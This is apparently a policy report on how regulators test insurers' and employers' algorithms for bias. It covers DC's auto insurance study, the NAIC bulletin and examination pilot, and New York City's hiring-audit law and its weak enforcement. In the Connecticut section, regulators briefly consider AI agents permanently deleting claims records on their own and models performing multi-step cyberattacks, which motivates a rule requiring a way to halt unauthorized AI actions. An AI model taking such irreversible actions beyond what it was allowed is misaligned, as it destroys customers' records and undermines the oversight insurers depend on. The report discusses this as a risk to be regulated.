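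The department announced the review in June 2022, in *Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Protects Residents from Auto Insurance Bias* (2022), and sent insurers its data request in February 2023. By April 2024 consumer advocates were complaining about the wait, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter Calling for Swift Release of Report on Unfair Bias in Auto Insurance* (2024). A draft appeared that May, and the DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) released the final findings in November. Consulting on the design took eight months. Some of the regression printouts in the report date from August and September 2023, more than a year before the final release, so the statistics were probably not the slow part.

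### Which differences should count as an explanation?

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) replied that the study's method was flawed and that, even so, its results did not support a claim of unfair discrimination. The department thought the gap deserved more work. The two disagree mainly about what a fair test should control for.

Suppose an insurer charges drivers with low credit scores $200 more, and 50% of Black drivers and 20% of white drivers have low scores. Black drivers will pay $60 more on average than white drivers. A regression of premiums on race will show this gap unless it controls for credit scores, in which case it will show no gap.

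The argument for controlling for risk factors is that insurance prices are supposed to follow risk. The actuaries told Colorado early on that judging insurers by outcomes for whole groups was "a fundamentally different standard" from the one they were used to (American Academy of Actuaries). If a life insurance test does not control for health history and one group has more heart disease, the test will flag even a perfectly accurate model, because the model will deny more of that group's members. The insurer could then pass only by ignoring information about who is likely to die sooner.

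Controls can hide the bias a regulator is looking for. Insurers set premiums mechanically from a rating plan that doesn't mention race. If the regression includes every factor in the plan, it will explain every premium and the racial gap in premiums will vanish, whatever the factors are, so every insurer would pass. Some factors that look like measures of risk may also reflect unequal treatment. For example, DC's insurance department accepted driving records as a control but noted that Black drivers' extra infractions might come partly from how police enforce traffic law.

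The department compromised by allowing a factor if there was no reason to expect it to correlate strongly with race, or if it had a "rational explanation". That term comes from an NAIC paper and means a plausible account, which an ordinary person could follow, of why the factor affects risk. Age and driving record passed. The department argued that credit scores and homeownership discounts had no such explanation, though it hadn't collected data on them. A trade group's executive told Congress in 2023 that studies tied credit scores directly to hard braking and acceleration. The department answered that it would accept braking itself as a control, but that an insurer using a stand-in for braking should have to show that the stand-in predicts risk more than it tracks race. It has not yet designed a test to weigh the two.

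The insurers are right that a gap in premiums alone proves little, and the District's loss figures are a good reason to take them seriously. But losses don't settle the matter either. The department pointed out that wealthier drivers can pay for small repairs without filing a claim, park off the street, and drive on better roads. These differences in wealth make Black drivers more expensive to insure without making them worse drivers. Whether they should pay more as a result is a political question that statistics can't settle. Colorado's legislators largely sided with the insurers when they excused gaps that losses reasonably explain.

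That answer makes the regulator's work harder, because somebody has to match premiums to claims. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) described some of the difficulties with Colorado's car insurance request. A six-month policy can produce claims after the data period ends, and some claims take years to settle. Companies also write the same price rule in different ways. One multiplies the premium by 0.8 for drivers with a good characteristic and by 1 for everyone else, while another uses 1 and 1.25. The relative difference is the same, but combining the figures without adjustment produces errors. The actuaries offered to help the Division with the matching.

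## How are other state insurance departments examining insurers' AI?

Other state insurance departments have mostly examined insurers' AI by asking questions about it. They can draw on the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 and its questionnaire for examiners, which 12 states tried out in 2026. Neither document requires an insurer to measure whether its models treat racial groups differently.

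### What the model bulletin expects

According to *Regulatory Update*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the NAIC treats AI in the bulletin as one more way for insurers to do things that the law already regulates. State laws on unfair trade practices apply to a denied claim whether a person or a program denied it. The bulletin therefore describes what a department expects an insurer to do to comply with existing prohibitions, and adds no new ones.

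The bulletin mainly calls for insurers to have a written program for the responsible use of AI. Senior managers should run the program and answer to the board, and it should cover a system's whole life. The insurer decides how strict its controls should be by judging the risk to consumers, including how much harm a decision could do and how closely a person is involved in it. Much of this resembles Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1, but that rule covers only models that use outside consumer data, while the bulletin covers any AI system that makes or supports a regulated decision.

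The NAIC also expects insurers to check a vendor's data and models before relying on them. Where possible, the contract should let the insurer audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The qualifier "where possible" weakens this expectation considerably, because a small insurer that buys a widely used score has little power to change the contract. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group on AI in August 2026 that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026).

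The bulletin only encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination. It sets no method or schedule for testing and contains no request for results.

The bulletin also lists what a department may request in an investigation or examination (Carrier Management, 2023). Examiners can ask for the written program, an inventory of models, the models' data sources, records of validation and testing, and vendor contracts. Insurers without a written program should expect the same questions.

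NAIC members adopted the bulletin in December 2023, after months of public comment and some last-minute debate (Hilton, 2023, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*). Each state's department then decided whether to issue it. By early 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia had done so (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*).

Because the bulletin is guidance, a department can't penalize an insurer merely for lacking a written program. It would have to show that the insurer broke an underlying law, such as by handling claims unfairly. The department also doesn't receive annual reports, as Colorado's does, so it learns about an insurer's AI only if an examiner asks.

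### The four exhibits, tried on an imaginary insurer

The bulletin lists what insurers should have ready but doesn't include standard questions for examiners. The NAIC's working group proposed a set in the summer of 2025, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. A year later the group renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The supplement is optional for states, and examiners can use it during an examination or on its own. It is not a certification or a rating. It has four exhibits. The details below come from version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared for public comment in September 2026.

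Suppose a car insurer called Prairie Mutual sets prices with a formula and uses generative AI to summarize claim files. It also buys a fraud model from a vendor. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100, and adjusters delay payment on any claim above 80 while they investigate. Prairie handles 10,000 claims a year, half of them from mostly Black neighborhoods. Nobody at Prairie has noticed that the model flags 12% of claims from those neighborhoods and 6% of the rest, even though fraud is equally common everywhere.

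**Exhibit A** is a table of AI uses. A full answer contains 104 counts, eight for each of 13 business areas, from marketing to reinsurance. Prairie would report how many AI systems it uses in each area, how many it introduced recently, and how many models have a direct impact on consumers or a material effect on its finances. Under a separate request, Prairie would list its models by name, with the risk level it assigned to each.

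The examiner would learn that Prairie uses AI in claims and fraud detection. But a model has a direct consumer impact only if it automates a decision or "augments" one by suggesting an answer. A system that just provides information counts as "support". Prairie could argue in good faith that a fraud score is only information for the adjuster, and enter zero for models with direct consumer impact. An examiner who looked only at the counts would then move on. This matters because Dan Mathis of Iowa, who helped present an earlier draft, told the working group that regulators expected to use Exhibit A most. The list of models makes the mistake easier to catch, since the fraud model should appear there with a description of its effect on consumers.

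Prairie's pricing formula is a generalized linear model, or GLM. It multiplies a base price by a number for each factor, such as 1.4 for a driver under 25 and 0.9 for a clean record. If regulators didn't treat GLMs as AI, an insurer could price every policy by algorithm and still report no AI in pricing. Version 5.0 treats GLMs as a kind of machine learning but counts them separately so that examiners can concentrate on newer systems.

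**Exhibit B** covers governance. A department can send it as a checklist or as a longer set of questions that call for written answers. On the checklist, the insurer has to state whether it has a written AI program, what its board did, and the document name and page number where it deals with each of 16 topics, including vendors, staff training and consumer complaints. On the longer form, it has to state whether people who did not build a system test it, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

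Prairie has a good policy, which requires a yearly bias review of every high-risk model (page 14). But the examiner can't tell from the policy alone whether anyone carried out the review, or did it competently, and would have to ask for the review itself.

Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model. They cover the model's version, who built it, whether the insurer can modify it, its limitations, when the insurer last tested it, and whether any regulator has taken action over it. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk. Prairie rates the fraud model "moderate" because an adjuster makes the final decision, so the examiner might never see an Exhibit C for it.

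If the examiner spotted the model on Prairie's list and asked anyway, Prairie could reply that it had validated the model for accuracy and identified no unfair discrimination. Both claims could be true, because Prairie never compared flags across neighborhoods. Insurers completing the exhibit are asked to "discuss" testing for unfair discrimination but not to report rates by race, and the exhibit sets no standard that the results must meet.

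**Exhibit D** lists 25 types of data, such as criminal convictions, income, voice analysis and social media activity. The insurer explains how its models use each one and names any outside supplier. Prairie would disclose that the fraud model uses addresses, past losses and a consumer score from a named vendor, and would truthfully report that the model does not use race. Its answers would not show what goes into the vendor's score or how much the address affects the model's results.

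Exhibit D gives the examiner the best chance of finding the problem, because an examiner who sees addresses in a fraud model would naturally ask whether it flags claims from one kind of neighborhood more often. None of the exhibits collect the data needed to answer that. Reading a sample of claim files, a normal part of a market conduct examination, probably wouldn't be enough. In a typical sample of 100 claims, 50 from each kind of neighborhood, the examiner would see about six flagged claims from one and three from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the full year's claims, the counts would be 600 and 300, which chance could not explain. The examiner would therefore need Prairie's whole claims file and somebody to analyze it.

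### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states began trying out the exhibits in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The trial was scheduled to run until September, though the NAIC expected some states to finish later.

Each state chose its own insurers for the trial, though regulators coordinated their choices. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, who chaired the working group, said in the spring that states had generally approached insurers based within their borders, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026), a law firm's alert. In December 2025 Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, expected only ten companies to take part, according to Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC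 AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, legal advice for insurers, warned that some states might make participation mandatory.

Some states added the exhibits to market conduct examinations they had already planned. Others used them in financial examinations, or in the desk reviews of company finances that departments do between examinations (NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026)). Others sent them out as a questionnaire with no examination attached. States could also drop or add questions. This flexibility probably made it easier for states to join, but it limits what the pilot can show. If a company in one state gave fuller answers than a company in another, the reason might be the company, the questions, or the fact that only one of them was under examination.

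Houdek explained in February that the working group kept the first version broad to gather as much information as possible, and would use the pilot states' experience to narrow the questions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Regulators in the pilot planned to meet monthly but met nearly every week. In August, Nicole Crockett of Florida said the states' close collaboration made the pilot effective.

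Regulators have said much less about what they learned from the companies. Houdek's public update in August covered the process and schedule, but not how many models the insurers reported or whether any examiner found a problem. The best hint came from Ommen, who said responses varied by company and asked Imsirovic whether insurers were starting to put their AI procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of what AM Best heard came in conversation. Companies were keen to describe how AI would improve their business, but Imsirovic had not seen much documentation. The most common answer to questions about governance was that a human was in the loop.

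An insurer's answer that a human is in the loop is hard to evaluate from a form, because it would be true even if an adjuster had agreed with the fraud score 2,000 times in a row. Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged a system's result, changed it or stopped the process. Version 5.0 asks insurers whether a person is involved in decisions that affect consumers, and how they find and fix errors, but not how often the person overrules the system. Adding that question would take little effort, and an examiner could understand the answer without knowing statistics.

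The main evidence of how companies reacted is what NAIC staff changed. Staff surveyed companies through September and used the early responses in version 5.0. Many of the changes clear up confusion. Staff defined an AI model as one component of an AI system, so that companies would know what to count. They added a materiality threshold, a dollar amount below which an insurer can leave out a model's financial effects, and let either the regulator or the company set it. They also explained that pilot companies had often received several exhibits as a field test, and that other companies might get shorter requests.

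As of late August, the plan was to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days, publish version 6.0 in October for another 14 days of comment, and put version 7.0 to a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting in November.

### What the insurers and the consumer representatives wanted

Trade associations heavily criticized the questionnaire before the pilot began, and one of their worries was duplication. According to November 2025 NAIC minutes, LaCosta Wix of America's Health Insurance Plans asked whether several commissioners might examine different parts of the same company at once. Regulators partly addressed this by letting an insurer point to answers it gave another state. The second state may now accept those answers if they are still current, but does not have to.

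Confidentiality was another concern, and David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the group that the association would submit comments on the wording. In version 5.0 each state keeps the answers confidential under its own law, so a national insurer's protection could vary by state. Regulators planned to rely on their examination powers, which usually come with confidentiality. The insurers have a reasonable case, because an inventory of fraud models would be useful to people who commit fraud. But under strict secrecy the public can't tell whether a department did anything with the answers, which is already a problem with Colorado's filings.

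The associations also thought that regulators were asking for too much. The American Council of Life Insurers sent back a marked-up draft, and another written comment collected by the NAIC suggested that its privacy working group might be a better place for questions about data. Filling in 104 counts is a real burden, especially for a company that must do so separately for several lines of business. The burden is much lighter for a company that already has an inventory of its models, which it can offer to submit instead. Companies that don't know what models they have face the most work, and regulators should most want to question them.

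To ease the burden, regulators cut several questions in November 2025, and in 2026 they added a sentence stating that the governance questions create no new requirements. One of the cuts seems like a mistake. Exhibit A in the first draft requested information about consumer complaints. Regulators removed that request after hearing from industry, though they told the working group they still considered the information important. Version 5.0 covers whether the insurer's program deals with complaints about AI, but not how many there were. Complaint numbers are imperfect because customers often don't know that software was involved, but they were one of the few items that would have given an examiner information about results.

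Consumer representatives asked for things that a questionnaire for examiners could not provide. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, wanted people to have the right to review and correct the information that insurers' systems use about them. Eric Ellsworth of Checkbook Health asked who is in charge when an AI system makes a decision and what a consumer can do about it, but the working group put off his question.

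Another objection to the exhibits is that they review paperwork. Every answer comes from the company, and the examiner checks it mostly against the company's other documents. The exhibits are still a reasonable first step, since examiners can demand data once they know which models exist. For a department that has never asked an insurer about AI, a list of models is real progress. But this approach only works if the examiner has the time and skill to get the data and use it.

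### A model law, a vendor registry and Connecticut's proposal

Kochenburger's requests would need legislation, so the working group has also debated whether the NAIC should draft a model law on AI. A model law could make the bulletin's expectations binding, with penalties for insurers that ignored them, in any state that enacted it. Mayer Brown's *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) covered the question after the group's summer meeting that year. By the fall, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organization of state lawmakers, was working on its own model act.

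Snyder told regulators in November 2025 that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law and preferred further guidance. Kochenburger worried that leaving the subject off the next meeting's agenda would delay consumers' rights. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner and the group's chair at the time, replied that regulators had made no decision and that they could poll NAIC members on consumer protections such as disclosure. He also suggested that the pilot could reveal gaps in existing law.

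This order of work is sensible, but the pilot was better suited to finding out whether examiners could get answers about governance than whether consumers were being harmed in ways that current law doesn't cover, because the exhibits don't measure harm. If the pilot found few problems, that would be weak evidence that no new law is needed.

Regulators have debated vendors separately, in an NAIC working group on third-party data and models. One idea is to require companies that sell data and models to insurers to register with regulators. At present an examiner usually has to go through the insurer, which may not know how the product works. If 40 insurers use the same fraud model, 40 examinations could each produce the same vague description of it. With a registry, one department could question the vendor directly and share what it learned. Imsirovic gave another reason to look at vendors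 as a group. A flaw in a widely used product can affect many insurers at once, but each insurer sees only its own dependence on the supplier.

The main difficulty is that insurance departments license insurers and agents, not software companies, so most would probably need new legislation to make vendors register. Vendors would also want protection for their trade secrets. In the meantime, regulators could build a rough substitute for a registry from Exhibits C and D, in which insurers are asked to name their vendors. If their confidentiality rules allowed it, twelve states could pool those answers and would soon know which products appear most often.

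Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed going further. On December 4, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that the proposal would require ongoing testing and would also require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorized AI actions. Both requirements address a weakness of one-time examinations. The week after an examination ended, an insurer could give its claim summarizer permission to issue payments without changing the model's name or version, and the examiner's file would not reflect the new permission.

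Regulators had discussed this risk in August. Imsirovic described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of how well advanced models carried out multi-step cyberattacks. Performance improved by 59% with no retraining when the testers let the models process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance division was more worried about AI agents, which take actions on their own. An employee can step in with the right information when a chatbot misleads a customer, but can't recover claims records that an agent has permanently deleted to free up storage space. Imsirovic, who saw agents mainly in early trials and low-stakes jobs, said most insurers were not yet running that sort of system.

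A requirement to halt unauthorized actions should be fairly easy for a small department to check. An examiner can ask the insurer to demonstrate the mechanism and show the log from the last time someone used it. Ongoing testing is harder to enforce because much depends on what the insurer tests for. Accuracy tests would show whether a fraud model still catches fraud, but discrimination tests would raise the same questions about estimating race and explaining gaps that Colorado has been trying to settle since 2023. Connecticut could move faster by letting each insurer design its own tests, but examiners couldn't easily compare the results.

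## What does New York City's hiring law require, and what have employers published?

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use automated hiring tools have had to have the results tested by race and sex every year and publish the numbers on their websites. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, and they can keep using the software whatever the results. By November 2024, researchers had found only 44 reports, many with gaps that make it hard to tell how the software treats applicants.

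### What an employer must do

The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it took effect in January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed two versions of its rules before adopting a third, so enforcement didn't start until July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), which includes the rules, exempts spreadsheets, calculators and software that only transcribes or translates.

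An employer may not use an AEDT unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool in the employment section of its website, and keep both there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

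An employer can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on its website, and ten business days later it can use the tool for any job it advertises. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so a candidate who objects to the tool may have no option except not applying.

The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a city office, and to remote jobs attached to one. It covers screening at any stage, so an employer can't avoid it by having a person make the final choice. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific position. It doesn't cover a tool that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, according to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the software. The vendor may arrange an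 audit for its customers but doesn't have to.

If a tool advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor then divides each group's figure by the highest group's to get an impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The first example in the rules has 23 ratios. The calculations do not cover age or disability.

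The median is convenient because the auditor doesn't need to know how the employer uses the scores, but it can hide a large gap in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 4%/16% = 0.25.

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to reach any particular result in its audit. The rules include an invented audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The DCWP confirmed in its answers that the law requires no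 particular action after an audit.

### When does a score "substantially assist" a decision?

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the DCWP's rules, an employer does this if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
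- It uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose two hotels, the Harbor and the Lakeside, buy the same program, which scores résumés from 0 to 100. The Harbor ranks candidates by weighting the program's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and experience at 30%. Because the score counts for more than either of the other factors, the law requires the Harbor to have an audit, publish a summary and give notice. The Lakeside weights the three equally, so the score doesn't outweigh the others and the law requires none of these steps, even though an applicant would get the same score at both hotels.

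The Lakeside's software may even have more influence. If its managers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80 for interviews and experience, while the program's scores range from 10 to 95, the program will mostly determine the final ranking. The DCWP's test is based on the weight an employer assigns to a score, which can differ greatly from the score's effect.

Many employers probably don't assign weights at all. A recruiter who glances at a score before reading a résumé might meet the second condition on some days and not on others. Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the law gives no one a formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool isn't covered. Some employers told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but this rules out only the first condition.

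An employer can also avoid the law because the rules cover only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. A formula whose inputs and weights a manager sets by hand is outside the law, even if the employer uses it to reject thousands of people.

Letting employers decide whether the law covers them makes a candidate's protection depend on how the employer describes its own process. The approach has some merit, since regulators commonly leave firms to make this judgment, and a law that applies only to heavy users of software may persuade some to rely on it less. Wright and colleagues proposed covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, whatever the employer does with it. That would cover both hotels, along with some employers that ignore the score. The broader rule still seems reasonable, because a vendor can arrange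 one audit for many customers, and an agency could check whether an employer has the software much more easily than how much weight its recruiters give the score.

### The first search, and "null compliance"

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for the documents. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might.

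| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both a notice and an audit report. The documents were hard to find. Students who ran out of time without finding a notice or a report had often clicked through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the documents in a website's footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions, often next to privacy policies and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits.

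The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were ignoring the law. An employer might have posted nothing because it used no AEDT, had decided that its tool wasn't covered, hadn't heard of the law, or was still looking for an auditor. It might have had an audit and kept it private, which would break the law, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. It could also legally have sent its notice by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications.

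Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The 14 reports from employers with jobs in the city give the number that complied, but the compliance rate also depends on how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. If 15 did, nearly all of them complied, but if 150 did, fewer than one in ten complied. Searching harder for documents would not provide the missing number, because it depends on what happens inside each company.

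Consumer Reports emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the students had missed, and one said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. That last reply is some evidence that the law changed behavior, though nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were fairer. Outsiders could not check any of the answers.

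The DCWP may be able to learn more than researchers can. Its commissioner has subpoena authority, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. However, Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 itself gives the agency no power to investigate proactively.

The reports that employers did post looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Hiring software may be mostly even-handed, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Those employers have a fairly strong incentive to do so. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day for later ones, or $547,500 over a full year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing.

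There is some direct evidence that employers have withheld audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas and didn't reply when the researchers contacted it, though it may have stopped using the tool. Still, the published ratios can't be assumed to be typical of hiring software in the city.

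### What is in the published audits?

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one was lost unless someone had saved a copy. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. No later count of the same scope appears to have been published.

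The law requires a new audit each year for as long as an employer uses a tool. The team found 25 reports for 2023 but 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of them. The other 12 organizations may have stopped using their tools or broken the law, so null compliance makes the second year as hard to interpret as the first. The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find one for 86% of the audits.

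In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, in which nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low, because an audit can contain many ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one. The samples also differ, so some of the remaining gap could reflect a real difference between them.

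All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a nonwhite group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, and small groups probably account for some of them. In the rules' first example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American women, 7 of whom the tool selected. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

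The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the auditor explains why and still publishes the group's numbers. This avoids alarming results based on a handful of people, but it also means that Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often get no ratio year after year, even if a vendor's customers together have screened thousands of them.

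Another problem is which group's rate the auditor divides by. The rules require the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because of how one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, combined its data. Dividing by a lower rate raises the ratios. If three groups advance at rates of 50%, 45% and 38%, the third group's ratio is 0.76 when the auditor divides by the highest rate and 0.84 with the second highest.

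### Made-up applicants and repeated results

About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how the tool had treated real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what the other 9% used. The rules allow test data when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the DCWP has not defined that phrase or set standards for test data.

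Some auditors used this freedom to choose test data that could not reveal how the tool treats applicants. At least one generated fake scores with a standard random-number function. Random numbers don't depend on race or sex, so about half of every group will score above the median and the ratios will be close to 1, however biased the actual tool is. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. One audit based purely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green for "clear".

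The rules let an auditor pool historical data from many employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. This helps small employers, but the rules set no minimum contribution. An employer that added 50 applicants to a pool of 500,000 could post the result as its audit, and a reader would learn almost nothing about that employer.

The researchers found reports from different employers that appeared to contain the same results, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports that DCI Consulting Group did for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, seemed to share some underlying analyses. This could be legal if the analyses pooled data from several employers. But a job seeker who compared Pfizer's report with Burlington's might think that each company had separately found the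 software fair, when the two reports seemed to share some of their numbers.

Pooling can also hide bias in particular jobs, because the employers that contribute data may have used the tool for different kinds of work. Suppose a tool advances 600 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 300 of 1,000 white applicants for finance jobs. In total it advances 800 of 2,000 applicants in each group, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1, although the ratio for finance jobs is 0.67.

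*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real decisions by one vendor's software on 4 million applications for 1,700 positions at many employers. At 10.62% of positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 26% of the applications that Black people submitted went to those positions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that earlier work had averaged across all the positions a vendor screens for. The study did not evaluate New York's audits, but an audit that pools positions under the city's rules could average away this kind of gap.

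Eleven auditors produced the 44 reports, and three firms did more than half of them: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%. With so few auditors, one firm's methods can shape much of the public record, as DCI's way of combining data did with the ratios above 1.

### How much can missing data hide?

Job applicants can decline to state their race or sex. The city's rules exclude these applicants from every calculation and require the auditor only to report how many there were. The DCWP also bars auditors from inferring race or sex, so they can't use a method like BIFSG, which insurance regulators rely on. The ban avoids BIFSG's errors but leaves gaps in the data. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, more applicants had missing data than complete data.

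The researchers worked out how much difference the missing people could make. For each group, they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to it. The group's true selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected all of those people and highest if it had selected them all:

selected / (known + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to be in a group, and 50 other applicants did not state their race. The published rate is 0.40. The group's actual rate could be as low as 40/150 = 0.27, if all 50 belong to the group and none were selected, or as high as 90/150 = 0.60, if all 50 belong to it and all were selected. If the top group's rate is 0.50, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which meets the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2.

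In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, this method gave a lower bound below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. For the smallest groups, even a little missing data meant the ratio could take almost any value.

The 70% figure shows only what the data can't rule out, so it doesn't measure how often the tools discriminated. It is very unlikely that everyone who declined to state a race belonged to one group and that the tool treated them all the same way. The groups also can't all be at their lowest bounds at once, because the same 50 people can't belong to every group.

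Gerchick and colleagues therefore also tried assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. Under that assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28%. They thought this was too generous, because earlier research suggested that people who leave these questions blank are not a typical sample. The table shows how the assumption changes the example.

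| Assumption about the 50 missing applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out, as in the published audit | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All in the group, all rejected | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All in the group, all selected | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Half in the group, all rejected | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Half in the group, all selected | 0.52 | 1.04 |

The ratio could fall below this bound, which assumes that the top group's rate stays at 0.50. For example, the top group might have 100 known applicants, and 38 of the missing people might be in the first group and rejected, while the other 12 are in the top group and selected. The first group's rate would then be 40/138 = 0.29, the top group's would be 62/112 = 0.55, and the ratio would be 0.52. The difference from the bound is tiny here, but it could be larger when more data is missing.

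The employer knows how many of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown were selected by the tool, and using that number would narrow the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommended that audits report selection rates for these applicants, which the law does not require. If the tool selected 20 and rejected 30, the group's selection rate would be between 40/130 = 0.31, if only the 30 rejected applicants belonged to it, and 60/120 = 0.50, if only the 20 selected applicants did. The ratio would then be between 0.62 and 1.0. That range still includes 0.8, but it is a little over half as wide as before.

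## How has New York City enforced its hiring law?

New York City has hardly enforced Local Law 144. By early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began, there were no publicly known fines or lawsuits under the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for job applicants to complain, and very few did. State auditors criticized this approach in December 2025. A new commissioner has since made the agency enforce much more aggressively, but mainly on fees, subscriptions and wages.

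### A law outside the agency's expertise

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the DCWP's then commissioner told a city council committee that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the outgoing administration of Mayor Bill de Blasio had given it no new resources to fill the gap. She also called the bias audit a novel concept that was undefined at the time. This is a little unfair to the council, whose law defines the audit as an impartial evaluation that tests for disparate impact, but the DCWP did have to work out which numbers an auditor should calculate.

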